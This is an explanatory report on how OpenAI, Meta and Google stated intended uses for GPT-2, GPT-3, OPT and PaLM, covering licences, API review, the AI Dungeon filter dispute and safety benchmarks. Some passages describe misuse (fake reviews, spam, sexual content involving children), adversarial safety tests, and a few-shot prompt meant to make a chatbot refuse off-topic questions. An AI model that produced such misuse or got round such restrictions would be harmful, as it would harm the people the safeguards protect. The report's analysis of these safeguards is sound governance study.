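OpenAI had no such means of enforcing the card. A chat-bot maker who skipped the bias study did not breach the licence and did not have to tell OpenAI that the chat bot existed. Solaiman and colleagues describe monitoring public forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2, but they do not describe checking whether deployers had studied bias. In any case, OpenAI intended the card only to give people "a sense of the issues inherent to language models".

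### What people built

People soon used GPT-2 for much more than research. In November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues listed uses in code completion, writing tools, poetry, games and chat bots. Grammarly, which sells a writing assistant, had published a paper on correcting grammar with the model. A former OpenAI intern had developed Deep TabNine, a code-completion tool. Others had built interfaces that let GPT-2 post on Reddit and Discord.

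The games included AI Dungeon by Nick Walton, a text adventure in which the model continues the story after each command from the player. It later moved to GPT-3. The game matched the card's forecast almost exactly. Because it interacts with people, Walton should have studied its biases before launch under OpenAI's advice. OpenAI's report does not record whether he did, and nobody was required to ask him.

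Talk to Transformer, which Adam King launched in May, let people use GPT-2 without programming skills. In a teaching case from Santa Clara University, students were told to type a sentence about an accident or an assassination into the site and read the output. The case's example starts with a sentence about a real mayor of Baltimore going to prison, and appears under a warning that the text was "NOT REAL" and that students should not share it. These were members of the public using GPT-2 directly, and the text concerned a real person's alleged crimes. The site's owner could not have predicted whose name a visitor would type, so a bias study would have covered only part of the problem.

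Adapting the model also became easy. Max Woolf's guide *How To Make Custom AI-Generated Text With GPT-2* took readers through fine-tuning in a notebook that ran on a free Google machine. Anyone with a Google account and a collection of text could make their own version. The "practitioners" now included people who had never trained a model, and OpenAI had no reason to expect them to read the card first.

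Most of these uses were harmless, as far as anyone could tell. They matter for the constraint test because they went ahead on the same terms whether or not their makers followed the card. The known cases of restraint have other explanations, since the card did not yet exist when Hugging Face decided in May not to release a large GPT-2 model, or when Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had set out to copy the full version, decided in June against publishing his.

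### Whether staged release constrained more

Because of the staged release, companies could not download OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model for any purpose until 5 November 2019. The delay also depended on evidence. OpenAI said in August that findings from a partner, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model, could change its plan to release the largest one. In November it reported that people had given text from the largest model an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest, and cited this small difference as a reason to go ahead. Withholding the model meets this report's definition of a constraint, unlike the advice in the model card.

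OpenAI restricted access by model size rather than by purpose. Anyone could use the smaller versions for any purpose, including some that OpenAI feared. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version, available since February, to write convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon. Meanwhile, researchers who were not partners could not examine the largest model, even though researchers were its primary intended users.

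Other groups also replicated GPT-2, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model that month and described the work in *OpenGPT-2*. OpenAI had not disclosed how it filtered its training text, so Gokaslan and Cohen assembled their own collection and released that too. A large model of this kind was therefore available about six months after GPT-2 was announced, roughly three months before OpenAI released the full version.

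It is harder to say whether the delay prevented harm. Solaiman and colleagues found some online discussion of misuse but, in the forums they could monitor, no evidence that anyone had acted on it. They admitted that states and skilled criminals would be difficult to observe. They attributed the early discussion to media attention after the February announcement. The decision to withhold the model surely caused some of that attention, and so helped to publicize the danger. The lack of visible misuse after August is weak evidence either way, because the delay may have worked or the model may not yet have been much use to criminals.

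In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report, notes that the GPT-2 release caused debate but that some researchers still recommend staged release. She also gives an example of how easily it can fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and somebody leaked the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, 12 days later.

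Bommasani and colleagues recommend independent audits during a staged release, with a neutral third party deciding who gets early access so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. OpenAI chose its own partners for GPT-2 and could block a publication on safety grounds. It left the task of studying bias in a GPT-2 chat bot to whoever downloaded the model. Under the recommended arrangement, an auditor might have done that study before the public could use such a bot.

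## GPT-3: access rules in place of a list of uses

In June 2020, OpenAI began offering GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, as a commercial service. Axios (2021), in *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open*, gives its size as 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times that of the largest GPT-2. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers, and customers reached it through an API (application programming interface), which let their software send text and receive GPT-3's continuation.

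OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model as it had published GPT-2. The first was that sales would pay for its research. The second was that the model was so expensive to run that only large companies could have used a downloaded copy. The third was the risk of misuse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* quoted OpenAI on the day of the launch as saying that "it is hard to predict the downstream use cases of our models". OpenAI therefore thought it safer to widen access gradually than to release a model it could not take back.

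Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford explains in *Structured Access* (2022) that this kind of control depends on keeping the model, because a developer who releases the files cannot limit them to harmless uses. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Some people could not use it at all, while others found substitute code online and could use it for anything.

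### The "Model Use" section

OpenAI had published a model card for GPT-3 by 18 September 2020, and its code page for the model lists the card among the files. OpenAI's *InstructGPT Model Card* (2022) describes a later version of GPT-3, which the company had fine-tuned to follow instructions with the help of about 40 contractors who wrote and ranked answers. OpenAI credited Mitchell and colleagues for the format but wrote two paragraphs under the heading "Model Use" instead of answering their three prompts on use.

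In the first paragraph, OpenAI says the intended direct users are developers who access the model through the API, including those new to AI development. They may build systems "across a wide range of functions", which OpenAI does not list. It also expects researchers to keep studying the model. In the second paragraph, OpenAI requires users to follow its usage guidelines and terms of use, because of the model's limitations and "the breadth and open-ended nature of its capabilities". OpenAI reviewed every use before a customer released it to real users, and could revoke access afterwards.

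Unlike the GPT-2 card, the section does not list uses such as chat bots and poetry, or warn about uses that require the generated text to be true. A developer who wanted to know whether OpenAI would allow a product had to read the guidelines or ask. This made the card less useful as a lasting record, because OpenAI could change the guidelines without updating the card. Someone who reads the card years later can learn who decided which products to allow, but not which products were allowed.

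Researchers came first among GPT-2's users and could download the model, but this order also changed with GPT-3. OpenAI ran a separate academic programme, which in September 2020 had tens of thousands of applicants and places for "a very limited number" of them. The programme gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so a linguist studying GPT-3's grammar probably had a long wait.

OpenAI was more specific about the model's limitations. It repeated several from the GPT-3 paper, including loss of coherence over long passages and a tendency to produce stereotypes. It also stated that GPT-3 had learned largely from English, was best suited to English text, and did worse in other languages and in dialects that were rare in its training data. OpenAI listed this only as a limitation, although a developer could easily turn it into an out-of-scope entry specific to the model, of the kind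 that OpenAI had failed to write for GPT-2 and Bangla.

That choice is defensible, because a model that does somewhat worse in Portuguese may still sort Portuguese emails well enough. But OpenAI did not say how much worse the model did or name the dialects, so a software firm in Lisbon would have had to find out for itself.

OpenAI wrote that perhaps the greatest weakness of InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 was that it usually did what the user asked, even when this could cause harm. When researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The training had made the model more useful to everybody, including customers with bad intentions, so OpenAI had more reason to check who its customers were.

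### How OpenAI judged a product

In 2020, a developer needed OpenAI's approval twice, first to access the API and again to launch a product built with it. VentureBeat reported that access was open only to "qualified customers". OpenAI published examples of the questions it asked before approving a launch. They covered whether OpenAI currently supported the use, how open-ended and risky the product was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

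According to Shevlane, OpenAI sorted the answers into three groups. It considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and prohibited others, such as spam. It decided case by case on the rest, including social media posts, based on the sensitivity of the subject and other considerations. OpenAI therefore still had a list of uses, but it kept the list outside the model card and added a middle group, for which the 2019 format has no field.

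Open-endedness was a key factor in these decisions. OpenAI thought that misuse was most likely where a product let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt with little effort. For example, one company might offer a text box that accepts any prompt, while another offers a tool that drafts replies to hotel reviews. The hotel tool accepts only the text of a review and stops after 100 words, and an employee decides whether to post the draft. Both products use the same model, but the hotel tool would be of little use to a propagandist. OpenAI's recommended safeguards included limits on topic and length, human approval, filters, monitoring and restrictions on who could use the product.

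OpenAI's documentation suggested that it would probably accept a chatbot that answered only questions about mathematics. Shevlane shows how a developer could build one without further training. The developer's software places a few sample exchanges before each user's question. In two of them, the chatbot answers a question about mathematics. In another, a user asks who the Democratic candidate was in the 1996 US presidential election, and the chatbot replies that it deals only with mathematics. GPT-3 tends to continue a pattern, so it should refuse other off-topic questions too. OpenAI could see the prompts sent through the API, so it could in theory notice if the developer later removed the restriction.

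Shevlane calls this a "hope", and a few examples in a prompt are weak protection against a user determined to get round them. But they do make the product easier to test. A tester could send it 500 questions about mathematics and 500 about other things, then count the mathematics questions it got wrong and the other questions it failed to refuse. Nobody could have designed such a test for GPT-3 as a whole.

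Review also let OpenAI treat products in the same field differently. A reviewer could accept a tool that rewrites appointment letters in plain language and reject one that diagnoses patients. Shevlane suggests that a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illnesses can turn away customers who plan to use it for that, without having to remove medical text from the training data. The GPT-2 card's entry on uses that require true text would have ruled out most of medicine, but in March 2021, in *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps*, OpenAI invited developers to build health care products.

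As a condition of approval, OpenAI required developers to put safety measures in place before launch, such as limits on how fast a user could generate text, identity checks, or a person to approve the output. It then monitored the products for signs of misuse and attacked some of them to look for weaknesses. OpenAI also built a filter that labelled text as safe, sensitive or unsafe, and set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms.

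In September 2020, OpenAI listed grounds for ending a developer's access to GPT-3, including harassment, intentional deception, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). Developers could also lose access if their products had too few safeguards against misuse by users, so carelessness alone could be enough. None of the sample questions mentions bias by name, although OpenAI said it was working with developers on ways to detect and reduce it.

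By March 2021, OpenAI reported more than 300 applications in use and an average output of 4.5 billion words a day. Reading all of it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would have taken 37,500 people. A modest team could review 300 applications before launch, but monitoring their output required software.

### How unpredictable the uses were

OpenAI said it judged products one at a time because it could not know the model's uses beforehand. Participants at a workshop in October 2020 discussed the same difficulty. According to the summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said GPT-3's wide range of abilities made it hard to map all its uses or ensure that they were safe. Since people can type in anything, it is "a priori impossible to anticipate all potential behaviors of the model".

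Mitchell firmly rejects this reasoning when a company uses it to justify releasing a model and seeing what happens. OpenAI's position was similar, since it said it would learn from its partners what problems arose in real use. Two years of experience support parts of both views.

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing GPT-3. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation but found a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and the acting out of racist fantasies. It had failed to anticipate some kinds of misuse, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. Spam had been on its list of prohibited uses since the launch, so OpenAI had foreseen that problem but perhaps misjudged its scale. A list written in 2020 could have named most of these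 problems, but could hardly have ranked them by how common they would become.

The limit on output length is better evidence for OpenAI's approach. OpenAI set the limit because it worried about long misleading articles, which people running earlier influence campaigns had written by hand. A pilot study then indicated that the limit had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger. A model card written in 2020 might well have put long news articles out of scope but not short posts, and nothing about the card would have prompted a correction.

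Written rules still helped. OpenAI admitted that it had taken longer to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. A company that waits to see what customers do has to judge each new use while people are already relying on it.

### AI Dungeon

The access rules changed at least one popular product. AI Dungeon, a text adventure by Nick Walton's company Latitude, started on GPT-2 in December 2019 and added GPT-3 in July 2020. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI promoted the game in its marketing and required most customers, but not Latitude, to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content. The game was a risky product by OpenAI's criterion because players could type anything and the story would continue from it.

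Many players used this freedom for sexual stories. One player discovered a security flaw that exposed every story in the game, and he used it to download several hundred thousand. He searched a sample of 188,000 for sexually explicit words and found them in 31 percent. Word searches are a rough measure, but even half that figure would have made sexual content a common use of the product.

According to OpenAI, a new monitoring system showed in April 2021 that some players were prompting the game to write about sexual encounters involving children. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling its players. Players complained to Wired that even mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning, and objected to Latitude's plan to have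 staff read private stories that the filter had flagged.

Latitude gives a different account in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*. It recalls noticing the stories itself and approaching OpenAI, which then changed its content policy to prohibit them. Latitude agreed with the prohibition but had very little time to comply, and it wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real". It could quickly write its own filter or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked the sex and fantasy violence common in adventure games.

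Utah Business, however, reported that the content already violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI probably needed no new rule, since under its September 2020 FAQ it could already cut off products with too few safeguards. But the FAQ did not mention sexual content, and OpenAI had exempted this one game from its filters. Latitude knew that stories about the sexual abuse of children were unacceptable and had banned players for them before, but it had less reason to expect a sudden demand for filtering across the whole game.

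Under the new controls, AI Dungeon also used software to ban players, and some of the bans were mistakes. Players then found unsafe material in the text that Latitude had used to fine-tune the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new version, but concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also learned from such material. As a result, the game sometimes generated prohibited content unprompted, and some players lost their accounts over text they had not written.

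This may be partly because, as OpenAI later acknowledged, it first regarded GPT-3 as "an internal research artifact", not a product, and filtered toxic text out of the training data less aggressively than it might have done. The use OpenAI had in mind during training thus affected what the model learned, and those effects remained when the purpose changed and customers began using it. An intended-use statement for a commercial release could usefully include what the model was for when its developer chose the training data.

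OpenAI's rules constrained use in a way the GPT-2 card could not. They applied to a specific customer, Latitude, which stood to lose the model its business ran on and changed its product within weeks. The pressure came from OpenAI's content policy and its control of the API. Neither Latitude nor Wired mentions a model card in describing the dispute.

An access rule puts pressure on a company only as long as the company needs that particular model. In early 2021, OpenAI was Latitude's only supplier of language models. Latitude ended the manual reading of stories in August 2021, and it has since changed its main supplier and no longer depends on a single one.

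### Open sign-up and a longer list of prohibitions

In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately (OpenAI, 2021). Peter Welinder, OpenAI's vice-president of products and partnerships, told Axios that he expected a lot of value from having more developers build solutions to the problems around them.

OpenAI continued to review applications before they went live. IT Pro reported in *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* that it was unclear whether OpenAI would still review individual projects, and OpenAI did not reply when IT Pro asked. However, OpenAI had mentioned the review in its announcement. Two months later, it wrote in the InstructGPT card that it reviewed all applications, and in March 2022 it still listed the review of use cases among its safeguards.

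As OpenAI made GPT-3 easier to start using, it prohibited nine categories of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult, political, spam, deception and malware. The GPT-2 card's exclusions had not included spam or deception, but customers could now lose access for producing either.

The rules applied to people who "knowingly" generated such content or let others do so. The deception category covered false or misleading text, which GPT-3 could produce without anyone intending it. A company that published a false medical claim from GPT-3 in good faith would not have broken the rule. OpenAI was more likely to catch the problem in its review before launch, which covered the product and its risks as well as its maker's intentions.

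OpenAI gave an unusual reason for prohibiting adult content. It said that its system could not yet "reliably discern harmful from acceptable use", and that it meant to permit some uses when its filters improved. The rule therefore restricted deployment and also recorded uncertainty, though about the filters rather than GPT-3 itself. The rule also appeared stricter than the demands on AI Dungeon in the spring, when Latitude promised its players that the game would continue to support consensual adult content.

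### The reviewer was also the seller

OpenAI earned money from the products it approved. Shevlane, who favours controlled access, says an obvious criticism of such a system is that it concentrates power in the hands of AI developers. They may make bad choices, particularly if they have a commercial interest in selling the service, and may not have to account for them. Participants in the 2020 workshop had also left open who should get access and why.

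AI Dungeon partly supports the criticism. OpenAI advertised the game and exempted it from the filters it imposed on most other applications, and the trouble arose there. Money may not have been the motive, since a filter for violent or sexual language might have made a game about sword fights unplayable, and Latitude later rejected OpenAI's filters for roughly this reason. But an outside reviewer with nothing to gain from the game's success might have insisted on some other protection before launch.

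OpenAI was open about the commercial purpose. It said at the launch that it needed revenue for its research. In 2022 it wrote that it was committed to safety work even when this made its models less commercially useful, but it also argued that safety and commercial usefulness often coincide. Customers strongly preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, partly because it was less likely to produce harmful or incorrect text.

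This is a fair point about accidents, since few customers want a support bot that insults people. It applies less to products that harm someone other than the customer. OpenAI's own example is fully automated copywriting, which may benefit those who publish the text while harming the wider supply of information. A seller has an incentive to approve such a product, and outsiders then have only its promise to rely on. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. In its reports of March 2021 and March 2022, it did not state how many products it had turned down, a figure that would have helped outsiders judge how strict the review was.

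Customers also complained that OpenAI could change the rules whenever it liked. OpenAI had said from early on that it would keep revising the categories of use it supported, partly to allow more of them. Shevlane counts this flexibility as an advantage of controlled access, because a developer can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. Because of the same flexibility, Latitude had to rebuild part of its product in a hurry. A notice period would have been reasonable for a change to, say, the permitted length of outputs, but it is harder to defend for stories about the sexual abuse of children.

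Shevlane's main answer is that someone other than the developer could make or supervise decisions about access. Governments could set the rules, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to minors, or independent bodies could set standards. A shared platform could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which abilities. He presented all of these in 2022 as future possibilities.

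He also disputes the idea that publishing a model distributes power more fairly. Each user gains the freedom to run it, but no say in how anyone else runs it. He compares this to making handcuffs widely available, which does not spread the power to arrest people because the law gives that power to the police. Similarly, a company can use AI to monitor its employees, but they can hardly install the same system to monitor their boss. This is a good argument against treating open release as democratic in itself. However, it does little to justify a review by the seller, because AI Dungeon's players had no say in OpenAI's rules either.

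## OPT and PaLM: statements that a model is for research only

OpenAI's customers could use GPT-3 but could not examine the model. On 3 May 2022, Meta released OPT (Open Pre-trained Transformer), a family of language models designed to match GPT-3 in size and performance, and offered researchers the weights. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) argued that restricted access had kept researchers from studying how and why such models work, and so had slowed progress on problems such as bias and toxicity.

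A month earlier, Google had presented PaLM (Pathways Language Model), which has 540 billion parameters. Google did not release the weights, so outsiders could not use PaLM at first. Meta and Google both later built other systems on their own models, and those systems show how each company treated its model in practice.

### What Meta wrote in the OPT card

The model card in the OPT paper's appendix follows Mitchell and colleagues' format and covers all three of their prompts on use. Meta released the largest model, OPT-175B, for research into language models, "especially as it pertains to Responsible AI". The intended users are researchers and "the related research community". Under out-of-scope uses, Meta wrote that OPT-175B "is not released for production use or real-world deployments" because its shortcomings make commercial use premature.

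Meta excluded uses of OPT by setting rather than by task. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it did not list likely applications. For example, a researcher may study how OPT summarises contracts, but a law firm may not rely on the summaries. Meta therefore did not have to foresee a new use to exclude it.

Meta's card does not define "production", "real-world" or "commercial", and the terms do not mean the same thing. If a hospital lets patients try a free chatbot as part of a study, the use is real-world but not commercial. A company that tests the model on old emails and then deletes the results is using it in a commercial setting without deploying it.

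"Premature" also suggests that the exclusion could end. Zhang and colleagues wanted researchers to measure the limitations of large language models before companies deployed them more widely, but they set no threshold for deploying OPT, such as a maximum rate of toxic replies.

The out-of-scope entry in OPT's model card is generic by the name-swapping test. Meta wrote that OPT has these shortcomings "like similar large language models", so the sentence would be equally true of GPT-3. The card refers readers to the body of the paper for the reasons specific to OPT.

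### The results behind the exclusion

Zhang and colleagues used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that range from harmless to offensive, to test how readily OPT-175B produces toxic text. They sampled 10,000 openings, had the model write 25 continuations of 20 tokens for each, and scored every continuation for toxicity. OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than PaLM or Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model on OpenAI's service. All three became more likely to do so as the openings became more toxic.

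A second evaluation used the Safety Bench unit tests, which present a chatbot with remarks at four levels of sensitivity and measure the share of its replies that are unsafe. The table gives the results for OPT-175B and for two much smaller chatbots that Meta had fine-tuned on selected conversations.

| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 0.033 | 0.261 | 0.567 | 0.283 |
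| BlenderBot 1 | 0.028 | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0.194 |
| R2C2 BlenderBot | 0.022 | 0.133 | 0.289 | 0.222 |

OPT-175B replied unsafely to more than half of the remarks in the "unsafe" group, over twice the rate of BlenderBot 1. Zhang and colleagues concluded that anyone who experiments with OPT for dialogue should first fine-tune it on curated conversations.

The figure of 0.567 depends partly on how the testers set up the model. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by another Meta team, later reported results from the same suite on OPT-175B with different prompts. In the corresponding group, 38.9% of replies were unsafe when the model received only instructions, and 28.3% when it also received examples. Few companies would accept even the lowest of these rates in a customer-service product, but the spread shows why a single number from a model card is a poor predictor of how the model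 will behave in a particular application.

Meta could have reduced OPT's toxicity. Zhang and colleagues cite more than a dozen papers on methods for doing so, but explain that they left these methods out of the first release because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. A less toxic model would have been a worse substitute for GPT-3, which researchers could not get. The research purpose therefore shaped the model as well as the card, and the exclusion of production use follows from Meta's disclosed decision not to apply these methods. OpenAI had also thought of GPT-3 as a research artifact when it filtered the training data, but then sold access to it.

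OPT-175B was, however, considerably better than Davinci at recognising racist and sexist statements. Its best F1 score was 0.812, against 0.672 for Davinci. Both misses and false alarms lower an F1 score, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Zhang and colleagues suspected that this result and the model's toxic output had the same cause, which was training on a large amount of unmoderated discussion from Reddit. They wrote that familiarity with toxic language might be desirable in some applications, and advised future developers to add safeguards or avoid the model, depending on the use. A moderation tool that only labels comments could benefit from the same familiarity that makes OPT a bad chatbot, but the card's blanket exclusion makes no exception for such a tool.

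The comparison with Davinci is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues used Davinci through OpenAI's service and thought OpenAI might have added safety controls to the original model. If so, they were comparing OPT with a model that had safety controls OPT lacked, and OPT's training data may explain less of the difference in scores than it appears to.

The two models were closer on stereotypes. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2 on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences, with a higher score meaning more bias. The models' overall scores on a second test, StereoSet, were almost equal.

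OPT-175B also had plainer faults. Given a direct instruction, it tended to write an imaginary dialogue that began with the instruction instead of carrying it out. It repeated itself and got stuck in loops. It also stated falsehoods, which Zhang and colleagues considered particularly harmful in health care and science. A product team might well have rejected the model for the first two faults before considering harm.

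### The training data had no excluded uses

The same paper contains a datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about the training data. One question is whether there are tasks for which people should not use the data. Meta answered, "None that we are currently aware of."

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Reddit discussions made the model more toxic and more prone to stereotypes. They could have advised against training a public chatbot on the data without further filtering. Another question is whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment or other harm in future uses. Meta did not answer it, and replied instead that its method of assembling the data "paves a way" for mining datasets on a large scale.

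Meta did not plan to distribute the assembled training data, so leaving out a statement of excluded uses for it may have seemed unimportant. But the component datasets were public, and other developers could combine them in the same way. They would have found carefully stated exclusions for the model but none for the training data.

### One licence and two ways to get the weights

Meta's licence for OPT-175B matched its model card, whereas GPT-2's licence had undone any restraint its card implied. The *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) lets people use, copy and modify the model only for non-commercial research. It prohibits commercial or production use, military use, surveillance and the processing of biometric data. These limits also apply to modified versions and to the text the model produces, so people may not sell books written with it, as one GPT-2 user had wondered about doing with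 that model.

A breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta can also end it at any time by giving notice. The right to use the model also depends on complying with Meta's "Documentation", which includes any written information Meta provides about the software. This would naturally include the model card, so a lawyer could argue that the card's entries bind the user. The argument would seldom matter, because the licence itself also bans production use.

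The licence restricts commercial use more tightly than most dangerous uses. Meta declared that it had not designed the model for "high-risk" uses, in which a failure could cause serious injury, discrimination or a loss of privacy, but it did not forbid them. Researchers who choose such a use do so at their own risk and must take precautions that keep people reasonably safe. A paid crossword app would therefore breach the licence, but a hospital's research project might not. Behavioural licences, such as the one for BLOOM, another large model from 2022, instead restrict a list of harmful uses.

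The same licence covered every OPT model, but access depended on the model's size. According to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), anyone could download the versions from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and a 66-billion-parameter version would follow. People had to apply for the 175-billion-parameter weights. Meta said it would grant access to academic researchers; people affiliated with government, civil society and academic organisations; and industrial research laboratories.

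Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) covers the first twelve weeks of applications for access to the model. More than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied by 26 July, and Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. It gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, had a university or laboratory email address, and described their plans in detail. Staff checked each form by hand before sending a download link. A rejection rate can't be calculated from these figures because Meta was admitting applicants gradually.

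Meta thus used the card's entry on intended users to decide who could have the model, judging applicants by who they were and what they said they planned to do. Some of those plans were close to practical use, including classification and prediction with clinical data and the moderation of online platforms. A team that had downloaded the model for research on moderation could later run the resulting tool on a live forum, which is probably production use, without downloading anything new.

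Meta would have had difficulty noticing use of OPT outside research. OpenAI could see the prompts that customers sent to GPT-3, but a university with OPT-175B ran it on its own computers. If Meta ended the university's licence, the university would still have the files. Meta had not checked who was using the smaller models. But OPT-175B required 16 specialised Nvidia processors to run, and their cost made a casual spammer unlikely to use it.

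### BlenderBot 3

The licence bound everyone except Meta, which owned the model. The only limit on Meta's own commercial use of OPT-175B was the company's judgement, as expressed in the card. IEEE Spectrum reported that Joelle Pineau, managing director of Fundamental AI Research at Meta, acknowledged a lot of interest within the company in using the model commercially. Many of Meta's groups deal with text and might want to build an application on it.

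On 5 August 2022, three months after the release of OPT, Meta opened a public website where adults in the United States could talk to a chatbot called BlenderBot 3. Shuster and colleagues report that they made its largest version by fine-tuning OPT-175B on conversations and on tasks such as writing search queries. Some visitors instead talked to a version with 3 billion parameters, which was built from a different model.

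Meyer (2022) reported for Fortune, in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, that the chatbot became offensive almost as soon as it was available. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta AI defended the demonstration as "part of the research", arguing that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory. In a note added on 8 August, Pineau called some of the replies painful to see but said that public demonstrations were important for closing the remaining gap before such systems could go into production. Users had to accept that the chatbot was for "research and entertainment purposes only" and might say untrue or offensive things.

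Pineau's explanation covers "production use", the first half of the exclusion in the OPT card, but it does not cover "real-world deployments" as easily. Shuster and colleagues call BlenderBot 3 "a deployed conversational agent" in the title of their report, and they argue that the best test of safety may be real conversations with real people. Meta had deployed a version of OPT-175B in the real world, in the ordinary sense of the words.

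Meta's best defence is that the card described OPT without the fine-tuning and safeguards added for BlenderBot 3. Zhang and colleagues had written in the OPT paper that future uses might need safeguards, "especially before any real world deployment", and had recommended fine-tuning for dialogue. Shuster and colleagues did both. They trained a separate classifier to detect unsafe messages, added a list of flagged words, and wrote fixed replies for subjects such as self-harm and Covid. When the system classified either side's message as unsafe, the chatbot changed the subject. Meta therefore followed the advice in the body of the paper but departed from the card's unconditional exclusion of deployment. If the card had said "not for deployment without further safeguards and testing", there would have been no conflict, and outside researchers would have understood more accurately what Meta considered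 acceptable.

With fine-tuning but no filters, BlenderBot 3 gave fewer unsafe replies than OPT-175B in three of the four groups of tests. But in the adversarial group its rate was higher, at 27.8%, compared with 22.2% for OPT-175B with instructions only and 16.1% for the original BlenderBot.

Meta reported that, with the filters on, users of the website flagged 0.11% of 260,000 messages as inappropriate, or roughly 290. Only a quarter of the participants gave feedback, so the true number was probably higher. In an earlier and smaller sample, users flagged 0.16% of messages from the version built on OPT-175B (about 15 messages) and 0.04% from the 3-billion-parameter version (about 6). Shuster and colleagues caution that they collected the two sets at different times.

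They also wrote that nobody should deploy a next version trained on the website's conversations before sufficiently studying how this training affected its safety, because some users would try to teach it bad behaviour. Meta later released conversations that users had agreed to share, with identifying details removed. ParlAI's *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, a page from Meta's dialogue research project, presents a successor trained with this feedback. It includes the safety analysis that the developers had called for and reports that the new model responds more safely in challenging situations.

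A university with a licence could probably have run a similar demonstration as non-commercial research. A start-up that hoped to sell a product later would have had more trouble, even if its chatbot was free. Meta had the same hope, since it wrote that the project could eventually lead to "useful production applications, such as virtual assistants". It evidently counted the early stages of product development as research, at least in its own work.

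### PaLM and medical questions

A developer can also permit later uses of a model only if someone first analyses the particular application. It is unconfirmed whether Google set such a condition in its card for PaLM or in the use section of its report on the successor, PaLM 2. Google's conduct is better documented, including who did the further analysis for one demanding application and what they published.

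*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) mapped how AI models and products depend on one another. It found that by March 2023 PaLM was at the centre of Google's internal work. The company had used it in models for vision, robotics, reasoning and medicine. Google's teams did not need a licence or an outside company's permission for any of these uses.

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues introduced Med-PaLM, a medical model, in the preprint *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), eight months after PaLM, and published the final version in *Nature* in July 2023. They began with Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Flan-PaLM correctly answered 67.6% of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best result.

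Patients ask open questions rather than the multiple-choice questions used in exams, so Singhal and colleagues selected 140 questions of the kind the public asks about health and had Flan-PaLM and a group of clinicians answer them. They also tested Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM that they had adapted to medicine with a small number of worked examples. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing their source.

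| Clinicians' rating | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Flan-PaLM had set a record on the exam questions, yet the raters thought that nearly three in ten of its longer answers could cause harm. A developer who relied on the exam score alone would have missed this. The study is a good example of the analysis a downstream use requires. The researchers started from a task and chose questions, raters and types of error to suit it, much as Mitchell and colleagues had intended for classifiers.

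The finding that Med-PaLM nearly matched the clinicians is less certain, because only one clinician rated each answer. As 5.9% of 140 is about eight answers, a few different judgements would have changed the result noticeably. Members of the public who rated the same answers still found the clinicians' answers more helpful. Singhal and colleagues called for further evaluation of safety, fairness and bias, and wrote that developers must overcome many limitations before such models are viable in clinical practice.

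The researchers also tested a rule that could make the model safer to use. Flan-PaLM answered each exam question 41 times, and they treated agreement among the answers as a sign of confidence. When they withheld answers to the 45% of questions with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%. A hospital could adopt a similar rule, but staff would have to handle nearly half the questions, and almost one in five of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

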